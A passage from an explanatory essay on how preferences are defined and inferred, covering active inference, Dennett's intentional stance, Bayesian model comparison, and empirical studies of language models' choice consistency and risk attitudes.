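| 50% | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0% | 2.12 | 0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses the reliable drink, but one that minimises risk, in this sense, chooses the drink that works 88% of the time, because its results match the preference distribution exactly. A preference distribution also fails to capture indifference. If the customer's distribution gave 0.5 to each outcome, she would rather toss a coin between being alert and being drowsy than be sure of either. To model an agent that has no preference about something, *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) sets the agent's preferences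 equal to its predictions, which amounts to "liking whatever we predict will happen".

This difference matters less when the agent has one dominant goal. If the distribution assigns a probability of 0.999 to being alert, a drink that is certain to work has a risk of only 0.001, so an unreliable drink can hardly improve on it.

Active inference agents also differ from expected utility maximisers in how they value information. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) rearranges expected free energy into expected value plus expected information gain. An agent that maximises expected utility usually looks for information only if it might lead to a better choice, but an active inference agent may try an unfamiliar tea just to find out what it does. An economist could represent this as a taste for learning, but would have to add that taste to the utility function.

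Torresan and colleagues tested how the choice of preference distribution affects what agents do and learn. Their simulated agents had to cross a nine-square grid from one corner to the opposite one, without knowing in advance where each move would take them. Some agents had a preference only about the final square, and others had a preference about where to be at every step. The preferences were either concentrated on one square or spread over several. The researchers ran ten agents of each kind for 200 rounds.

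All ten agents with concentrated, step-by-step preferences reached the goal in every round from the eighth on. Agents with preferences only about the final square failed more often, but they eventually found all six shortest routes and learned more about the grid. The researchers set all of these preferences in advance, as they would have had to set a reward, and the agents did not learn any of them by observing the world.

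### Supposing that one succeeds

Active inference is one form of planning as inference, in which an agent chooses actions by reasoning about probabilities. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes an active inference agent as reasoning backward from preferred outcomes to the policies most likely to bring them about. Another form leaves the agent's predictions unchanged and adds an event called success, which is more likely after some outcomes than others. The agent then assumes that it has succeeded and infers which action it probably took.

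Suppose the customer has an 88% chance of success if she is alert and a 12% chance if she is drowsy. The reliable drink gives her an 88% chance of success. The one that works 88% of the time gives her 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or 79%. The other two give her 50% and 12%. If all four drinks were equally likely beforehand, then given success, the probability that she ordered the reliable one is 0.88/(0.88 + 0.79 + 0.50 + 0.12), or 38%, the highest of the four. She now ranks the drinks as she would by expected utility, with the chance of success as the utility.

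The customer supposes that she will succeed only in order to choose an action. She doesn't have to believe it, and she would be far too optimistic if she did. Given success, even the drink that works half the time has an 88% chance of having kept her alert (0.5 × 0.88 ÷ 0.5), but someone who used this figure as a forecast would rely on it for a long drive. Her preference is in the numbers that link outcomes to success, and she could not learn from any amount of observation that being drowsy should count for 12%. In her case, planning as inference changes how we write the calculation but keeps belief and preference separate.

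### Does the world have to match, or the prediction?

Philosophers often distinguish belief from desire by direction of fit. In an example adapted from Elizabeth Anscombe, a shopper carries a list of what to buy, and a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the shopper has butter on his list but picks up margarine, he should change what's in the basket. If the detective wrote down butter, she should correct her list instead. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and desires are like the shopper's.

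Suppose the customer expects to be alert on 88% of mornings because she was alert on 88 of the last 100. After ten drowsy mornings in a row, her expectation should fall to 88/110, or 80%. If 88% is instead her preference for being alert, it should stay the same, and she should change what she drinks. Preference distributions in active inference usually stay fixed in this way. In *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, Vazquez Nuñez argues that if they responded to evidence, agents would gradually come to prefer whatever was likely, even if it was bad for their survival.

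The mathematics also suggests that preferences differ from ordinary beliefs. An agent that minimises risk needs two probabilities for the same outcome, one for what it predicts and one for what it prefers. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) criticises researchers for often using the same symbol for both, although the two are usually unequal. A customer who predicts a 30% chance of being alert but prefers 88% has a reason to order something stronger. She is not contradicting herself, as she would be if both probabilities were ordinary beliefs.

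Lewis's opponents and active inference theorists face the same difficulty, because credences have to change with evidence and wants often don't. Lewis's opponents let the belief respond to evidence and then struggle to keep it equal to the desire. Active inference theorists exempt the preference from evidence to keep it steady, which makes it hard to see why we should call it a belief.

The best-known objection to the theory, which involves the same issue, is that agents that act to avoid surprises should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply is that living things expect to be fed and warm, so starving in a dark room would surprise them. Suppose an agent's preference distribution assigns 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to going hungry. If the agent is sure to go hungry in the room, staying has a risk of −ln 0.05, or 3.0. Going out with a 90% chance of finding food has a risk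 of only 0.02, so the agent goes out.

But this works only because the expectation of food does not respond to evidence. If the agent had learned its expectations from a long time in the room, it might give being fed a probability of 0.05. Staying would then have a risk of 0.05 and going out a risk of 2.4, so it would stay and starve. A second reply is that the agent would leave because it expects to learn something outside. That explains why it explores, but once it knew the area well, it would need another reason to go out for food. Both replies help the theory predict what animals do, but the agent still needs something that works like a desire.

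Preferences in active inference are least like ordinary beliefs when agents are unsure what they want. Suppose one customer likes two new teas equally, while another is sure she will strongly prefer one but has no idea which. The second customer's preference distribution might be 0.88 and 0.12 or the reverse. These average to 0.5 and 0.5, which might also describe the first customer, but only the second has much reason to taste both teas before buying a month's supply. The learning terms in Torresan and colleagues' formula don't cover uncertainty about preferences, because they concern only what the agent observes and what its actions do.

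We can give her credences about which distribution is hers and let them change as she tastes the teas. But these credences are beliefs about what she wants, and the distributions still represent the wants themselves.

One reader of Vazquez Nuñez's post suggested that the theory is more flexible than this. In versions with many layers, only the deepest expectations, such as those about body temperature, stay fixed. Others change at different speeds, and the slower an expectation changes, the more it resembles a preference. Believing and wanting would then differ only in degree, and the theory would offer more than a new notation.

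Speed can't be the whole difference. The customer's expectation that winter will be cold changes very slowly, yet she does nothing to make it come true. If a want is a prediction that changes slowly, years of poor sleep should also gradually lead people to aim for poor sleep, which researchers could check. People get used to many things, but someone with long-standing insomnia usually expects another bad night and still wants a good one.

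## Preference attribution as an observer's prediction

The question "Does X behave as though it prefers Y?" can also be about what an observer of X should believe, rather than what X believes. In this sense, the café customer behaves as though she prefers tea if an observer should expect her to order it. He can check the claim by counting how often he is right, whether or not she has a mind.

A barista who doesn't know how she slept should think tea is 60% likely each morning. If he thought it was 90% likely, he would be willing to risk $9 to win $1 by betting on tea each time. Over the thirty mornings, he would win $18 and lose $108.

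### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this reading its best-known form. To take the intentional stance towards something, an observer treats it as a rational agent. He works out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose, and then what it ought to want. He predicts that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Under the physical stance, he would instead apply the laws of physics to its parts. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* contrasts the orbits of planets, which physics predicts well, with a game of Go played by the program AlphaZero, which is much easier to predict by assuming the program is trying to win.

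In an example from Dennett's 1981 essay "True Believers", a woman answers the phone and learns that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. A Martian who knew the position of every particle could make the same prediction, but only after an enormous calculation.

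In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argues that such predictions work because they pick up a real pattern. His example is a picture of stripes with some of the dots randomly flipped. He counts the pattern as real if some description of the picture is shorter than a list of every dot. Listing 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits. If 10% of the dots are flipped, describing the stripes takes a few dozen bits and listing the exceptions takes about 422. If half are flipped, the exceptions alone take 900 bits, so a description that uses the stripes is no shorter than listing every dot.

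By this standard, the customer's preference for tea is barely a pattern. Listing thirty orders takes 30 bits. Knowing that 60% of them were tea reduces this to 29.1, but stating that rule takes more than the 0.9 bits it removes. An observer who already has a record of how she slept can work out all thirty orders from the rule "coffee after a bad night, otherwise tea".

Dennett also accepts that two observers can see different patterns in the same data. One might use a simple rule with many exceptions and the other a complicated rule with few. If both can make money by betting on their rules, he thinks there may be no further fact about which of them has found the true pattern. This view suits agents with competing motives, because an observer can describe the customer without deciding whether the customer "really" has one preference or several. The observer still has to choose a description,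 and it helps to measure how strongly the evidence supports each.

### Comparing two descriptions of the same choices

Suppose an observer has watched X choose between A and B twenty times. X picked A in 9 of 10 trials in context 1 and in 4 of 10 trials in context 2. Before he started, the observer had two descriptions in mind:

- H1: X picks A 80% of the time everywhere.
- H2: X picks A 90% of the time in context 1 and 30% of the time in context 2.

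He can compare them by calculating how probable the results would be under each. If X picks A with probability p, the probability of picking A exactly 9 times in 10 is 10 × p⁹ × (1 − p), and the probability of picking A exactly 4 times in 10 is 210 × p⁴ × (1 − p)⁶.

| | 9 of 10 in context 1 | 4 of 10 in context 2 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under H1 | 0.268 | 0.0055 | 0.0015 |
| Probability under H2 | 0.387 | 0.200 | 0.078 |
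| H2 divided by H1 | 1.4 | 36 | 52 |

The results favour H2 by about 50 to 1, and almost all of the evidence comes from context 2. X picked A 40% of the time in that context, whereas H2 predicted 30%, but H1's prediction was much further off.

This doesn't mean that H2 is 50 times as probable as H1. By Bayes' rule, the observer has to multiply the ratio by the odds he gave H2 beforehand:

| Odds on H2 before the trials | Probability of H2 afterwards |
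|---|---|
| Even | 98% |
| 1 to 10 | 84% |
| 1 to 100 | 34% |

If the contexts are nights of good and bad sleep, starting odds of 1 to 1 might be reasonable, since tiredness affects many choices. If they are odd and even dates, the observer should start with odds far below 1 to 100 and remain unconvinced. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If X tends to repeat whatever it did last time, ten trials in a row provide less evidence than the table shows.

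### The cost of extra parameters

The observer above fixed his percentages in advance, but people more often choose them after seeing the data. The single rate that fits best is 65%, and the best pair is 90% and 40%. The pair makes the results 19 times as probable as the single rate does, but this comparison unfairly favors the pair, because two adjustable rates can never fit worse than one.

A Bayesian observer can correct for this by averaging over all the rates that a description allows, not just the best ones. The table gives the probability of the exact sequence of twenty choices, assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand.

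| Description | Adjustable rates | With the best-fitting rates | Averaged over all rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate everywhere | 1 | 1 in 420,000 | 1 in 1,628,000 |
| One rate per context | 2 | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 254,000 |
| A new rate for every choice | 20 | 1 | 1 in 1,049,000 |

The advantage of two rates over one falls from 19 to about 6 without any penalty added by hand. A description with more adjustable rates spreads its probability over more possible results, which leaves less for the ones that occurred.

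The last row is the statistical version of a ranking that includes the date. It fits perfectly if the observer sets each rate to 0 or 1 after the choice, but before the choice it amounts to tossing a coin. Two rates beat it by about 4 to 1. (It narrowly beats a single rate, because X's overall record is close to what a coin would produce.)

An observer who searches for a context that matters should also account for the search. Suppose he tried twenty ways of dividing the trials and kept the one with the biggest difference. If he had thought all twenty equally plausible, and one of them as likely to matter as none, then the odds of this division over a single rate started at 1 to 20. A likelihood ratio of 6 raises them only to about 1 to 3.

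### Choices in new contexts

Further trials are most useful in contexts where the descriptions' predictions differ most. If H2 is true, each new choice in context 2 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.8 on average, while each choice in context 1 multiplies them by less than 1.04. Starting from even odds, the observer would typically need eight choices in context 2 to reach 100 to 1, or about 125 in context 1.

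A third context is a harder test. H1 implies that X will pick A 80% of the time in that context too, while H2 implies nothing about it. H1 was therefore the stronger claim, although it turned out to be wrong. To derive a prediction from H2, the observer has to explain why the first two contexts differ. If X picks A less often in context 2 because it is tired, it should pick A more often after a nap and at an intermediate rate after a night of mediocre sleep. If the reason is that the café keeps A out of sight in context 2, moving A to the counter should remove the difference. Attributing motives to X is worthwhile if it leads to predictions like these and they come true.

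Under H2, "X behaves as though it prefers A" is a good prediction in context 1 and a bad one in context 2. Whether it is true overall depends on how often X chooses in each context. X will pick A more than half the time if context 1 makes up more than a third of its choices.

### Predicting someone and finding out what she wants

Some descriptions of an agent always predict the same behavior. For example, a tea lover who gives in to coffee when tired makes the same choices as a coffee lover who gives in to tea when rested. An observer who starts out thinking these two descriptions are equally likely will still think so after ten thousand mornings.

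Armstrong objects to relying on prediction. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he proposes a "preference stance", in which an observer treats something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. The stance is meant to find out what would satisfy a person, and he argues that the best description for this purpose may not be the best one for predicting what she will do.

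In everyday life, we seem to predict people better when we understand what they want. Armstrong suggests that this is because evolution gave us machinery for empathy, which models other people using our own goals and sense of what is reasonable, which are much like theirs. When we apply the same machinery to the weather, we imagine angry gods. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of a storm, but only to someone who already has the machinery for understanding anger. For an observer without it, the Thor explanation written out in full would be much longer than one in terms of electromagnetism.

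Armstrong concludes that a preference is an interpretation we adopt for some purpose, not a fact about a person. He says that an AI system that could predict people perfectly might conclude that they are fully rational, and that it would not be wrong. This goes further than his argument, which shows only that choices and simplicity do not pick out one set of preferences. Someone who takes preferences to be evaluations in the mind can accept that result and still think there are facts about them that are hard to discover. Someone closer to Dennett might reply that if two descriptions predict exactly the same behaviour, there is no further fact about which is right. But this reply does little to help the café customer's friend choose a drink for her.

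### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Researchers who want to infer preferences from behaviour have to make assumptions about how people's choices depart from their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but wishes he could quit. A program that modelled him as liking smoking could predict his behaviour well and still be wrong about what he values.

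In this method, an agent walks through a grid of streets and chooses a place to eat. The agent could be any of a large set of possible agents, which differ in how much they value each restaurant, their beliefs about which are open, how steeply they discount the future and how noisy their choices are. "Naive" agents expect their current preferences to last, while "sophisticated" ones foresee how theirs will change. A computer uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible agent is, given the path taken.

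One agent, Alice, sets off towards a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. Each place has one value on arrival and another a step later, which lets the model represent food that people enjoy and then regret. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 a step later, while the vegetarian meal is worth 2 and then 4. Alice discounts hyperbolically, dividing each value by one plus the number of steps until she gets it:

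| Where she is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the vegetarian meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start (5 steps from the doughnut shop, 7 from the café) | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Near the doughnut shop (1 step from it, 3 from the café) | 2.33 | 1.30 |
| Total without discounting | 2 | 6 |

One agent leaves home wanting the vegetarian meal but changes her mind when she gets close to the doughnuts. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. But if that route passes a closed noodle shop, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The computer assigns a probability to each explanation.

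The method can infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. In one case, an agent ate doughnuts on two outings and at the vegetarian café on one. A program that ignored changing preferences inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the vegetarian café. That is only slightly better than even, though it rises if the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy choices.

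To check such conclusions, Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of paths like Alice's and Beth's. The participants, who had already seen the agent go to the vegetarian café twice, rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. The program's conclusions are therefore much like people's. If Armstrong is right, no one could show more than this, because the program relies on the same assumptions as the people judging it.

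Evans and colleagues use the logit formula to allow for noisy choices, but they assume that no agent reliably chooses what it wants least. That assumption is sensible for people, but the computer could not have learned it from any path an agent took.

### Whether to attribute a goal at all

An observer may also wonder whether a system has goals. In "Agents and Devices" (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned Dennett's stances into competing hypotheses. They describe a device by a rule linking its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by a goal it pursues. The observer can then use Bayes' rule to calculate, from the system's behaviour alone, the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

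An object on a ten-by-ten grid moves six squares right, then four squares up, and reaches a lamp. If it is an agent, its goal could be any of the 100 squares, and it could take any of 210 shortest routes to the lamp, so this path has a probability of 1 in 21,000. If it is a device that could produce any sequence of ten moves, the probability is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about 1 in a million. The path is therefore about 50 times as likely if the object is an agent.

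But the answer changes if the observer expects devices to be simple. If he has a list of 1,000 simple rules, all equally likely, and one of them is "six right, then four up", the same path favours a device by 21 to 1. Orseau and colleagues accept that agency, as they define it, is relative to the observer's assumptions. The observer can learn more by moving the lamp, because an agent that wants to reach it should change course, unlike a device that follows the rule.

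In 2022, Zachary Kenton and colleagues turned this kind of test into a definition of an agent. They count a system as an agent if a change in how its actions affect the world would cause it to act differently. The robot that shoots at blue things fails the test because it keeps firing at holograms. The café customer passes if she stops ordering coffee when there is only decaf.

Other measures are a matter of degree. In 2024, Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed measuring how much better an observer can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with some noise, than by treating all its options as equally likely. Assuming that the café customer's goal is to drink tea every day improves predictions by only 0.03 bits per order. Assuming that the goal is to drink tea when rested and coffee when tired improves them by one bit, the most possible with two drinks. A goal that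 specified a drink for each date would do just as well, so the observer has to limit the possible goals before measuring.

### Language models as a test case

Language models, programs trained on text that can hold conversations and carry out tasks, are convenient subjects for these methods. Researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times without its earlier answers affecting the later ones. People disagree about whether such a model wants anything, so it also makes sense to start with what an observer should expect it to choose.

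Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise. For example, if the average utilities of two outcomes differ by 1 and the noise in each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose the outcome with the higher average utility 84% of the time.

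The fit improved as models became larger. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities therefore summarized these choices well, and they also predicted choices left out of the fit. They had some success in predicting answers to open questions too, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

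Pooling the two orders hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option listed will pick each outcome half the time, which looks the same as indifference. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured this directly. They asked twelve models to choose between two investments described by their expected return and risk, and to answer with a single letter. When the investments were identical, an unbiased model would have given each letter the same probability, but most of the models strongly favoured one. Buchanan and Foster point out that this bias does not affect the outcome when the options are the same, and they correct for it elsewhere by averaging over both orders.

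With that correction, the choices were orderly. Every model favoured investments with a higher return and less risk over ones that were worse on both counts, and when a model ranked three investments in a chain, its last choice agreed with the other two at least 86% of the time. Buchanan and Foster summarise each model's attitude to risk with one number, β, in the formula:

Value = expected return − β × (risk² + expected return²)

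Here risk is the standard deviation of the return, and both are in percent. The estimates ranged from 0.003 to 0.011, so all twelve models were averse to risk, but to very different degrees. The table applies two of these estimates to a pair of investments. It converts the difference in value to a probability using the logit formula and the scale that Buchanan and Foster estimated for each model.

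| | 6% return, 20% risk | 10% return, 35% risk | Chance of choosing the riskier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B), β = 0.0031 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 60% |
| Ministral 3 (8B), β = 0.0114 | 1.0 | −5.1 | 35% |

Someone who delegates investments to a model would want to know its preferences, and could also change them. Buchanan and Foster trained one model to have a β of 0.0045, then estimated β from choices that were not in the training data and got 0.00456. This is an unusually clear check that the method recovers a preference when there is one, because with people nobody knows the right answer in advance. It covers only investment choices that the models made without a chance to reason first.

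The models did much worse on context independence. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than both of the others, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how little this changed its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. The scores ran from 0.12, where the odds changed by a factor of 15, to 0.92, where they changed by about 17%. The order of the options mostly stayed the same, but an observer who used a model's choices from one menu to predict how often it would choose each option from another could be badly wrong.

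### When the question changes

The most disputed of these preferences concern human lives. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from forced choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare pairs of countries from the same set of eleven. It again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that offered it.

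Khan and colleagues conclude that the format of the question largely produced the apparent bias. The forced choices are still informative, because the inequality reappeared when the researchers repeated them. The neutral answers might also reflect training in what to say when asked about the value of lives. A system that had to allocate scarce medicine could not answer "No preference". But the comparison does rule out a description that leaves out the format, such as "GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than others", which predicts the model's forced choices but fails completely when a neutral answer is allowed.

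Smaller changes in format also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 survey questions about social and political opinions, and varied the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries when people answer the same questions. A researcher who used one format to decide which country a model resembles could easily mistake an effect of the format for a resemblance.

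A model's general statements are also a poor guide to its particular choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models to endorse or reject a principle, then gave them cases where it seemed to apply. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the share of answers that followed the principle changed by an average of 0.37 and 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But some of this change is not inconsistency. One question is whether people put looks before money when they choose a partner, and in the matching case the model plays a man choosing between two women. The model can answer that most people care more about looks and still pick the woman with the higher income, because the first answer is about people in general and the second is about one man's choice.

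*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of patience that resembles the test with a third context. A small model, Qwen3-4B, chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Its preference stayed the same when the order of the options was swapped. But when given a deadline of one to five years, which only the six-month option could meet, the model chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mainly on which option came first. An observer who had checked only that its original preference was stable would have had no warning of this. Of the 30 models tested, only some of the most capable chose the option that met the deadline in at least 95% of cases.

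Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked inside the small model and identified parts that affected its choices between sooner and later rewards. By adding a signal to the model's internal activity, they could raise the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of 3.4. This is better evidence about causes than any record of choices, because they changed the process and saw the choices change. But explaining what influences the model's choices doesn't make them consistent.

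People also use language models as observers, to estimate what a person would want. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a short description of a user's tastes and asked them about flights, flats and hotels. Some questions were about the most the user would pay for one item, and others were about how far the price of one offer would have to change to make it exactly as good as another.

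A model's estimates of what someone would pay for each option should agree with its direct comparison of the options. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $200 for hotel A, which costs $180, and at most $260 for hotel B, which costs $220. Hotel A would leave her $20 better off and hotel B $40 better off, so B could cost $20 more before she was indifferent. If the model's direct comparison instead implies that B would have to be $10 cheaper for her to be indifferent, the two methods lead to different recommendations.

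Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions fifteen times, so that random variation would mostly average out. No single set of dollar values fitted any of the six models' answers. The best-fitting values were off by 2% to 6% of the price for flights and flats, and by 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model.

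The results from Ford and colleagues show that an app that books hotels on a model's advice may book a different hotel if its designer phrases the question differently. They don't show that the models are less consistent than the travellers they were describing, because Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people, and the students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other were inconsistent in a similar way. Finding out which phrasing comes closer to what the traveller wants would require asking her.
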